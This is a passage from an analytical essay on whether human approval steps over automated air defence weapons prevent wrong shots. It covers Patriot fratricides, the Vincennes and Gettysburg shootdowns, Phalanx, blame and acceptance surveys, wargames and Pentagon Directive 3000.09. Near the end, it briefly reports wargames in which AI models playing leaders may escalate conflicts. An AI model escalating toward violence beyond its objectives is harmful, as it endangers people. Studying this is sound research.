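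In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the effects of automation on air defence crews, and he unsuccessfully urged Army developers to be cautious about automatic mode. He says Patriot's apparent victories in the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army confident. It then reduced the experience and training of its crews, even though tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. After the 2003 fratricides, a warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

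Hawley is the source for this account of having been right, but other evidence supports the claim about training. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of everything else in the sky.

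This history also explains Hawley's remark that officials counted "a warm body" at the console as positive human control. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He is also unsure what adequate training would be. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise reliably under those conditions.

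He wants to keep automation, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust the machine and when to check it. The Army added oversight to its engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's labels, but similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

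Hawley's evidence therefore gives limited support to both camps. It shows that a person at the console can add very little, as supporters of declared autonomy say. But declaring Patriot autonomous would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder or narrowed the missile criteria. It could have helped only by making the people responsible for those criteria examine them before the war.

### What a real approval step cost

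The Air Force approval rule that followed the F/A-18 shootdown gave people outside the Patriot battery a real veto. It removed Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, which is why Hawley says it took Patriot "out of the fight".

Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles arrived for it to shoot at. If one had, waiting for permission to fire, as the rule required, might have led to deaths on the ground. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

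Requiring approval only for shots at aircraft would not have prevented either fratricide, because in both cases the soldiers thought they were firing at a missile. To catch that kind of mistake, the approval step must also cover apparent missiles, which leave the least time for approval.

Patriot units had also moved from automatic fire to human approval in 1991. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that, early in the Gulf War, computers fired the missiles without a human decision. Stray signals from radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars entered through the open back of the Patriot radar, and software flaws caused the system to register them as targets. Patriots fired 22 or 24 missiles at these false targets; reports differ on the number. Units then switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire, and the department found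 no engagements of false targets after 23 January.

Engineers had also changed the software and put makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars, so the improvement can't be credited to the operators alone. The department presumes that the technical repairs ended the false engagements.

### How the Army and the Navy managed automation

Kahn and colleagues found that the two services had opposite attitudes toward their systems, along with different defaults and staffing. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system, while the Navy put responsibility on the sailors who ran Aegis. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to look at an unknown contact.

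Under the same manual, crews were to assume that a contact was hostile if time was short and no correct reply came. The Navy's scepticism towards its equipment therefore did little to protect an unidentified aircraft when crews could not make further checks.

Montgomery describes a physical consent step on Aegis ships, a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that can disable the missile launchers. While the switch is off, the system cannot complete an engagement alone. Combat systems operators told Montgomery that a human, specifically the commanding officer, should decide whether to use lethal force. They also distrusted Aegis, partly because they did not fully understand how its doctrine statements interacted and partly because they knew coastlines and weather could cause radar errors.

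Montgomery thinks this dependence on people is becoming dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional attack in which missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit a destroyer while its Aegis system waits for an operator's permission. The story isn't evidence of how often that would happen, but the time pressure is plausible. On the round figures used earlier, a missile that fast would leave about 9 seconds for a veto.

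The Army's record makes automation look worse than the Navy's does, but Army crews were defending against ballistic missiles while thousands of friendly flights passed overhead. The Navy's approach has also failed, and one of those failures killed far more people than both Patriot fratricides combined.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recorded data.

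The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran also used for fighters, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A sailor selected the airliner on an identification console but left the console querying the airfield area for almost 90 seconds. The console then showed a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The sailor reported the plane as an F-14 fighter, although it transmitted only a civilian code.

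Another sailor later reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, but the recorded data showed a steady climb. When the ship fired, the airliner was at about 12,950 feet. Several of the ship's crew remembered 7,800 feet, the height through which the wreckage fell 33 seconds after the missile struck. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit new information to that expectation.

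The veto window was not especially short. Captain Will Rogers knew of the possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, although he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. His air warfare officer wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers declined. Another officer warned that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. The people involved hesitated, dissented and in one case assessed the aircraft correctly, but Rogers still fired.

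Rogers's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on spoken reports. The air warfare officer could have checked the altitude on his own console but trusted his colleagues. Supporters of the veto hope it will add friction, but that depends on people checking the evidence separately, and here the crew passed along the same false report.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The inquiry supports only the narrower claim that the system's data on height, speed and identification codes were correct. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking. Vincennes had also marked the track "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14. The investigating officer thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the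 computer's data. But this doesn't show that an automatic Aegis would not have fired on the airliner, since that would depend on the firing rules its crew had entered.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that a correct report would have changed the decision, given everything else that worried Rogers.

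The inquiry found no culpable conduct by the crew. Crist gave the air warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the defence secretary agreed. Crowe held Iran principally responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gun battle. Relatives of some of those killed later sued in American courts.

### USS Gettysburg

More than 36 years later, on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. No one died. Business Insider reports that the crew mistook both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels.

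A year later, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributed the misidentification to too little training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. This is much of what supporters of a human veto want from a crew.

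Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the 152-page investigation found a long pattern of failed equipment as well as human mistakes. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes many causes, some of them systemic.

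The ships had been under continuous threat from missiles and drones. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) notes that officials still insisted the accident was preventable. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, which may have been a successful human veto within minutes of two failed ones.

### Phalanx, C-RAM and the aircraft lost over Kuwait

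Phalanx is the clearest example of a weapon built to fire without waiting for a person, but its accidents involve human errors as well as automatic ones. During an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, material meant to confuse radar. A Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, set to acquire targets automatically, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit Missouri. The gun fires so fast that a person would have had to veto the shots almost instantly, so the useful decision was whether to leave it in that mode with another ship in the line of fire.

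In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target over the Pacific. Both airmen ejected and survived. The Phalanx had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. The gunnery officer's order allowed the gun to fire while the aircraft was still within range, and investigators concluded that the order had come too early.

The gun has also worked at such short range that few other defences could have. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile, according to US officials. At an assumed speed of 300 metres per second, the missile was less than six seconds from the ship. Public accounts don't make clear whether the gun fired automatically or on a sailor's command, so the case shows the value of speed but not necessarily of automatic fire.

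C-RAM guns have shot down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases in Iraq and at the US embassy in Baghdad. Totals of rounds destroyed are evidence that the guns can hit their targets, but not of whether human approval helps. They do not include how often crews approved a shot without checking the target, rejected a false target or held fire because a helicopter was in the way.

The three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026 do not yet belong in this record. Early reports blamed ground batteries, but later ones blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If a pilot shot them down, the case has little bearing on automated ground defences.

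### The vetoes nobody counts

The following table sorts the cases by what the machine and the people did.

| Case | Classification | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Machine wrong, human deferred | The battery lacked codes and a wider air picture |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Machine wrong, human deferred | An ambiguous order triggered the launch |
| Patriot false targets, 1991 | Machine wrong, no human decision | Technical repairs and manual control came together |
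| Phalanx and USS Missouri, 1991 | Machine wrong, no human decision on the target | The crew had chosen automatic acquisition |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Human wrong | The main screens did not show live altitude |
| Phalanx and the A-6, 1996 | Human wrong | The gun also locked on to the wrong object |
| USS Gettysburg, two jets, 2024 | Human wrong | Equipment had also failed |
| USS Gettysburg, third jet, 2024 | Human may have stopped an error | The reason for not firing is unclear |
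| Patriot crew warned by a contractor, 2003 | Human probably stopped an error | The evidence is an anecdote |
| Patriot and nine Iraqi missiles, 2003 | Automatic fire largely correct | Crews may have approved some of the shots |

An eyewitness quoted by The Register (2004) said a representative of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" at the crew. If the track was false or friendly, the warning was a successful veto, but it came from the contractor rather than the operator and depended on someone with extra knowledge arriving in time.

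Errors that crews prevent are less likely to be recorded than wrong shots, so counting the rows doesn't show that humans stop few errors. A wrong shot leaves wreckage, grieving families and an official inquiry. When a crew correctly refuses a shot, the aircraft lands and its pilot may never know it was nearly fired on. The crew may not learn whether they prevented a fratricide or let an enemy escape.

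The public record contains mainly mistaken shots that went ahead and correct shots that succeeded, so researchers cannot work out from these cases what share of either kind crews stop.

Some restraint does get reported. A Central Command spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot units did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land. But the units held fire because real missiles could land harmlessly, not because a crew had correctly recognised friendly aircraft. We also don't know whether a person or the software decided to let the missiles pass.

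Assessments of Patriot could change greatly depending on how many false alarms it produced. CBS-11 (2004), a Texas television station whose reporters were with a Patriot unit, reported hundreds of false missile tracks that the Army's published record did not acknowledge. Its count needs some caution because the station also said that both downed aircraft had appeared as ballistic missiles, which conflicts with the British finding on the Tornado.

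The same public result, one wrong launch, could come from an excellent veto or a worthless one. If there were 300 false tracks and one led to a launch, the crews may have rejected the other 299, stopping more than 99 percent of the errors. If 295 disappeared from the screen before anyone had to decide, the crews stopped four of the remaining five. If all 299 disappeared by themselves, the crews stopped none.

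Early reports of how these weapons performed can be wrong. On 18 January 1991, a Patriot battery was credited with the first successful interception of an Iraqi Scud missile, but it had fired at a false target. Most reports did not correct the mistake until after the war. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe first said that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described how the inquiry contradicted both statements.

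Investigators could correct the Vincennes story because the ship had recorded its tracks and each console operator's actions, second by second. A navy could use such recordings to study engagements that its crews refused, and check each refusal against what the aircraft turned out to be. It would need to keep the recordings from uneventful days as well as from disasters.

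## Surveys and wargames on blame, legitimacy and deterrence

Both camps also predict how outsiders will react. If Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone applies, the public will blame the operator for a mistaken shot that the operator could hardly have prevented. Supporters of the veto expect people to accept a weapon more readily with a human at the console, and expect adversaries to see that human as a sign of restraint. Researchers have tested versions of the claims about blame and acceptance by asking people to judge short written scenarios, and have explored deterrence in wargames.

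### Blame when a human and a machine share control

The most detailed experiments are about cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) had Americans read online about a car that killed a pedestrian. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because they did not differ significantly. In some versions, a machine drove while a person stood by to correct its mistakes. This resembles control by exception, because the car carries on if the person does nothing.

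In the first study, with 786 people, the machine failed to swerve and the standby human failed to correct it. The human's blame score was 72.7 and the machine's was 57.2. A standby human supervising another human scored 74.0, so having a machine as a partner did not add to the human's blame, even though the gap between human and machine resembles a moral crumple zone. The machine scored about 68 when both drivers were machines and 57 when a human was on standby, so the human's presence reduced the blame on the machine and, by extension, its maker.

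A second study, with 779 people, included cars with only one driver. The table gives the ratings for the crashes in which nobody swerved.

| Who was driving | Person in the car | Car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human, with a machine on standby | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine, with a human on standby | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

The last two rows are a rough test of how blame shifts when a system no longer has a human supervisor. Blame on the person falls by 38 points, and blame on the car or its maker rises by 16. Supporters of declared autonomy would welcome both changes, although the rise is less than half the fall. Even as a passenger, the person still scores 33 for blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, cites earlier research suggesting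 that this is because people expect the occupants of fully automated vehicles to foresee possible harm. That expectation would apply more strongly to a captain who switches on an automatic firing mode.

These results only partly support the crumple zone claim. The standby driver could have swerved, and blaming someone who failed at a feasible task isn't unfair in the way Elish describes. The scenarios also involved a failure to act, whereas an operator under control by consent presses a button to approve the shot, and people may judge that differently. In a third study, with 973 people, the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, and the gap between human and machine disappeared. An officer weighing a possible airliner against a possible missile strike faces something closer to that dilemma than to a simple failure to brake.

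Awad and colleagues conclude that if people blame the machine less whenever a human was also at fault, juries will put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix it. They point to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, after which a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Later reporting found no evidence for it. The crash is a single anecdote, but it fits the worry that a nominal veto over a weapon draws attention away from design faults, such as the identification equipment that nobody fixed before Patriot was deployed to Iraq.

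Other experiments give conflicting results on who gets more blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contrasts Awad's result with an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a bad moral outcome, people held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another human. This supports the crumple zone claim more strongly than the car studies do, because having a machine partner increased the responsibility people assigned to the human. The study proposes that perceptions of autonomy explain the effect. If people blame the human because they assume the human was free to choose, telling them that the operator had 3 seconds to decide should reduce the blame.

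### Blame after a military strike

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) comes closer to testing that prediction. It reports three survey experiments on drone strikes, which used a representative sample of the American public and varied how autonomous the machine was. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. This weakens the claim that the public will blame the nearest human regardless of how much control that person had.

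The researchers, however, had told participants how autonomous the system was. In Elish's cases, such as Air France Flight 447, the public doesn't know this at first. People may therefore treat an operator as a scapegoat in the weeks before an inquiry reports, yet judge that operator fairly once they understand the system. If so, openness about the veto window would protect operators even if the navy kept its approval step.

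Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, examined responsibility higher up the chain of command. Their final sample had 307 people: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants read a version of Sparrow's example, in which a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human for half of the participants and an AI system able to make its own decisions for the rest. Participants rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 7.

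People considered the act equally wrong whether the pilot was human or an AI. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI pilot, by 0.89 standard deviations, a large difference. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human, by 0.65 standard deviations. In the United States and Germany, the general's responsibility rating was clearly above the midpoint of the scale only when the pilot was an AI. The average of the pilot's and general's ratings hardly differed between the human and AI versions.

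This supports the case for declared autonomy, because without a human at the controls people blame the person who ordered the mission. The ratings contradict the article's conclusion that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems. The general received less blame only when compared with a human pilot who had personally committed the crime. The experiment can't directly test the crumple zone, since neither version has an operator with a veto. It also describes a deliberate war crime, and people may be more lenient about an honest mistake over a radar track.

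Averaged across the three countries, respondents rated the AI pilot's own responsibility above the midpoint, although a machine can't be punished or explain itself to relatives. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a similar finding, that participants given stories based on real AI failures saw more wrongdoing by the AI but not by the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Calling a weapon autonomous could therefore lead people to blame the weapon instead of the people who chose its firing rules, which should worry supporters of declared autonomy.

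In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the human user less responsible when the story also included the AI system's developer, though the drop was clear only when the AI had a medium degree of agency. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They judged the developer about equally whether it had ignored safety evaluations for profit or had never carried them out. The stories were not about weapons, but the results suggest that people blame an operator less when they know which other humans were involved, which is a reason to identify designers and commanders before an accident.

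### What makes people accept an autonomous weapon

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when a survey gives them no further details. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, cites a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in which about 55 percent of American adults opposed such weapons, and international Ipsos polls in which about 61 percent of respondents did. In a 2020 Ipsos poll, 66 percent of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line, and 53 percent said that they would be unaccountable.

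Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, describes an experiment on how firm this opposition is. In a convenience sample, not chosen to represent the population, some participants read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops, and others read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives. Participants who read no justification were opposed, as in Carpenter's survey, but support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

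Carpenter objected in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016). By Horowitz's account, Carpenter argued that every scenario favoured the weapons, and that prompting people this way no longer measures their moral beliefs. Horowitz replied that the purpose was to test whether opposition would survive favourable arguments, and conceded that no version described the weapons as worse than the alternatives. Both points are reasonable. The experiment shows that a government with a good argument can win support, but a bad accident might lose that support just as easily. Protecting troops is also a broader purpose than shooting down a missile, so the study is only indirect evidence about defensive weapons.

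Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested more specific arguments in a June 2022 survey of 999 Americans. In the survey's hypothetical scenario, a UN-backed force in Nigeria had located a suspected insurgent camp in a village, and participants chose whether the commander should attack with a human-piloted drone or an autonomous one. The researchers varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. When participants were told nothing about this risk, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. The published odds ratios imply that this share rose to about 13 percent when both drones carried the same risk and to about 61 percent when the piloted drone was modestly more dangerous to civilians. Making the piloted drone much more dangerous added only about 5 points, a statistically insignificant increase.

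A military would probably win over many people if it could show that its automatic mode makes fewer mistakes. Weapons in use don't provide that evidence, because nobody has counted the errors that crews prevented. About a third of participants still wanted the human pilot even when that choice carried a much higher risk to civilians. They seem to value the human's role in a way that better accuracy can't replace.

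The same experiment tested whether a central promise of declared autonomy, that people will be held accountable, increases support for an autonomous drone. One group read that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk and would be held accountable for unlawful civilian deaths. Their support for the drone was roughly the same as in the group that read only that the risks were equal. With about 200 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points, but there was no sign of a large one. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57 percent thought legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone, yet this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. Naming who is responsible may be fairer, but it's unlikely to make the weapon popular by itself. However, the scenario didn't name the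 officers, and a captain who had publicly signed for a particular firing rule might have more effect on support.

The public's estimates of risk also depend on how researchers ask. When 300 Americans estimated the error rates of both drones side by side, they put the autonomous one at around 55 percent and the piloted one at around 37. Zwald and colleagues found that the degree of autonomy had little effect on trust in a system's reliability, although people trusted the operator less as autonomy rose. A direct comparison may prompt people to look for a difference they wouldn't consider when judging one system.

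Experiments outside the United States have produced similar results. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues gave people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China information about targeting risks and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese participants were more supportive overall. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect. This last result makes it less likely that the earlier American results came only from using terrorists as the target.

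*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7, where 7 meant completely appropriate. A defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention was the least accepted use in every country. The drop in support from human-supervised to fully autonomous uses was larger for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. Yet the autonomous defence system's average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89), so people may be willing to tolerate it even though they rank it last.

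Believing that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for that system, about four times as strong a predictor as moral opposition to lethal autonomy. If civilian AI becomes more or less popular, attitudes to autonomous weapons may change with it, regardless of how navies handle their vetoes. But the survey measured attitudes only once, so it can't show that a change in one would cause a change in the other.

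### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments distinguishes a nominal veto from a real one. Rosendorf's participants chose between a pilot who selects the target and a computer that does. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the lethal use classed as having a human in the loop was an AI system suggesting options for an attack. No scenario gave an operator formal power to stop the shot but only 6 seconds to use it. No experiment told people that a human approves every shot, later revealed that the approval was nominal, and measured their reaction. No study that does either has been found, although Bauer (2026), in *Autonomous Systems, Moral Responsibility and Control Architectures*, announced a talk by Kneer in March 2026 on a closely related subject.

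This leaves the main dispute over legitimacy open. People clearly prefer human control, and supporters of the veto can cite that preference, but the people surveyed presumably had real control in mind. Supporters of declared autonomy can predict a backlash when the public learns that a veto existed in name only, though they have no data on how large it would be.

A fairly simple experiment could test both views. Participants would read that a warship had shot down an airliner. Some would read that the operator had 60 seconds to stop the shot, and others that the operator had 3. The account would also vary whether the government had promised before the accident that a human authorises every launch or had declared that the weapon fires by itself. Participants would then rate how much they blame the operator, the captain, the designers and the government, and how much they trust the government.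 If the crumple zone claim is right, they should blame the operator almost as much with 3 seconds as with 60. If exposing an empty veto damages legitimacy, the government should lose more trust after the false promise than after the honest declaration.

People in these studies judged drones striking a village, a pilot bombing surrendering soldiers and a system destroying enemy units, but not a gun shooting down mortar rounds. They might accept automatic fire much more readily against a projectile with nobody aboard, as several campaigners against autonomous weapons do. Responses to hypothetical scenarios are also weak evidence of how angry the public would be after a real accident, with photographs of the victims and politicians offering competing explanations.

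### Wargames on deterrence

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems affect conventional conflicts. The players had crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

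This supports the argument that human delay can prevent a conflict from growing, but players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. An attacker has less reason to hope that a crew will hesitate if the weapon can fire without them. This only works if the attacker knows the setting, so openly declaring a defence autonomous might strengthen deterrence in a way that secretly switching it to automatic would not.

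RAND's finding that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones is less relevant to the veto than it might seem, because an attack on a destroyer risks killing sailors whether or not its Phalanx gun needs approval to fire. The game also suggested that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. If so, removing one approval step on a crewed ship seems even less likely to look like a weaker commitment.

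Escalation depends much more on what the weapon shoots at. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fear of "flash wars" and of autonomous weapons escalating a conflict through their speed. A small model shows when that could happen. Let *r* be the average number of hostile shots that each shot provokes from the other side. If *r* is below 1, a single shot leads on average to 1/(1 − *r*) shots in total, including the first. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected number grows without limit.

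Suppose two automatic systems attack each other's aircraft and *r* is 1.1. If people on both sides cancel one response in five, *r* falls to 0.88 and the exchange ends after about eight shots on average. Even a veto used this rarely would be valuable here, because its effect compounds with every round. This is a better argument for a weak veto than anything in the surveys, but it applies to weapons that shoot at crewed aircraft, ships or launch sites. For an interceptor that destroys incoming missiles, *r* should be close to zero with or without an operator, unless the weapon hits a crewed aircraft by mistake.

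A wargame can show that a chain of events is possible but rarely how likely it is. A single game that ends in unintended escalation is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent. Researchers would need around 90 games with a human approval step and 90 without it to show reliably that the step cuts the rate from, say, 50 to 30 percent. Players also know that nobody will die, so they may take risks that a real commander would refuse, or escalate partly to see what happens.

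Newer games have not filled the gap. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They studied how these vehicles would perform in battles between companies of soldiers, after deterrence had failed.

More recently, researchers have had AI models play the leaders. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes three cases and suggests that whether the models escalate depends more on the objectives a game sets than on their own tendencies, though it acknowledges that a few runs per case are too few to tell which explanation is right. Objectives could also distort the results of games with human players, since a team told to defend an ally no matter what may escalate regardless of how its weapons are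 set. To isolate the effect of a human veto in missile defence, researchers would have to keep the scenario and the players' objectives fixed, change only whether the weapon waits for approval, and include some tracks that turn out to be crewed aircraft.

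## What government rules and courts say about who decides and who answers

A veto in name only is most embarrassing for a government that has promised a human decision before each shot. The United States does not promise this in its main rule on autonomous weapons, although its officials sometimes talk as if it did. An American court has refused to let victims' families sue over the worst mistake an Aegis crew has made.

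### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require the judgment to concern a particular target. A captain who activates an Auto-Special rule in the morning may therefore satisfy the directive for a shot fired that afternoon.

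It also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. The console must also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director had lost track of this division of tasks.

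The directive allows for some wrong shots. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as removing all risk by never firing. This is the trade-off between wrong shots and missed intercepts, but the glossary gives no figure for what is acceptable.

The definitions are stricter than the main rule. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and a general class of targets does not count as a specific group. By these definitions, Aegis is semi-autonomous when a sailor fires after an Auto-SM alert and autonomous under Auto-Special, even though the captain chose the rule. Davidovic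 argues that choosing a class of targets can be morally equivalent to choosing one target. This argument may help to show that a human exercised judgment, but it does not change the weapon's classification.

The Pentagon already does part of what supporters of declared autonomy want, because its directive classifies these weapons as autonomous. The directive also assigns testing, training and legal review to particular offices, but it does not require anyone to name the person who will answer for a firing rule.

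### The exemption for local defence

Most new autonomous weapons need two extra rounds of approval from senior officials, one before formal development and one before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to bystanders and has passed a legal review.

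The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this extra review. To qualify, a weapon must be an *operator-supervised autonomous weapon* intended to engage materiel targets in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks.

An operator-supervised weapon is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive does not specify how many seconds that takes. If destroying one airliner is unacceptable, a gun that opens fire at two kilometres probably does not meet the definition, because nobody could react before the first burst. If only a series of wrong shots is unacceptable, a switch that stops the weapon after the third would be enough. The definition also concerns the designers' intent, so a weapon could meet it even if tired sailors rarely managed to use the switch.

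Materiel targets include missiles and mortar rounds. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "materiel", and that dictionary has long listed ships, tanks and aircraft. A crewed fighter can therefore be a materiel target. The exemption does not require the object to be empty, although people often describe it as covering objects and not people.

Local defence covers installations with personnel and platforms with people aboard. The weapon can be part of a network. It need not be at the installation it protects, and the directive sets no maximum distance. Another exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so saving lives cannot be the only reason for these exemptions.

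The directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation" either. A sea-skimming missile that leaves the operator 12 seconds to veto is surely time-critical. Four missiles arriving together could saturate one operator without saturating the weapon. A single slow drone that the crew has watched for ten minutes would be hard to fit under either term.

| Condition | Phalanx in automatic mode | C-RAM firing without approval |
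|---|---|---|
| Operator can stop it in time | Has an override, but it is doubtful for the first burst | Depends on how much of the round's flight is left |
| Materiel target | Missiles clearly, crewed aircraft probably | Rockets and mortar rounds clearly |
| Local defence | Protects its own crewed ship | Protects a base with personnel |
| Time-critical or saturation attack | Nearly always | Nearly always |

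Both weapons fit the exemption well, except that an operator may not be able to intervene in time. A C-RAM mode that required human approval for every shot would be semi-autonomous, but the directive treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous.

The exemption removes only the extra senior review. Ordinary testing, legal review, training and the requirement for human judgment still apply. Pentagon guidance must call for a written record that the weapon qualifies, and commanders may not use the weapon for other purposes without the senior approvals. However, the directive does not require the record to state how long operators have to veto a shot or how often they stop a wrong one in tests.

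As a result, some of the weapons that leave a human the least time to correct them receive less scrutiny from senior officials. That is reasonable for a gun that shoots at mortar rounds, but harder to defend for a weapon that must tell missiles from friendly aircraft. Ordinary reviews did not get Patriot's faulty identification equipment repaired before 2003.

### A loop that is not in the directive

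Directive 3000.09 does not contain the words "human in the loop", and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the omission was intentional. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind several of the experiments described earlier, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive.

Horowitz uses the Phalanx gun to show what the rule requires. A commander authorizes its use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic mode if more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. Both are human judgments, but neither has to be about the particular missile the gun destroys.

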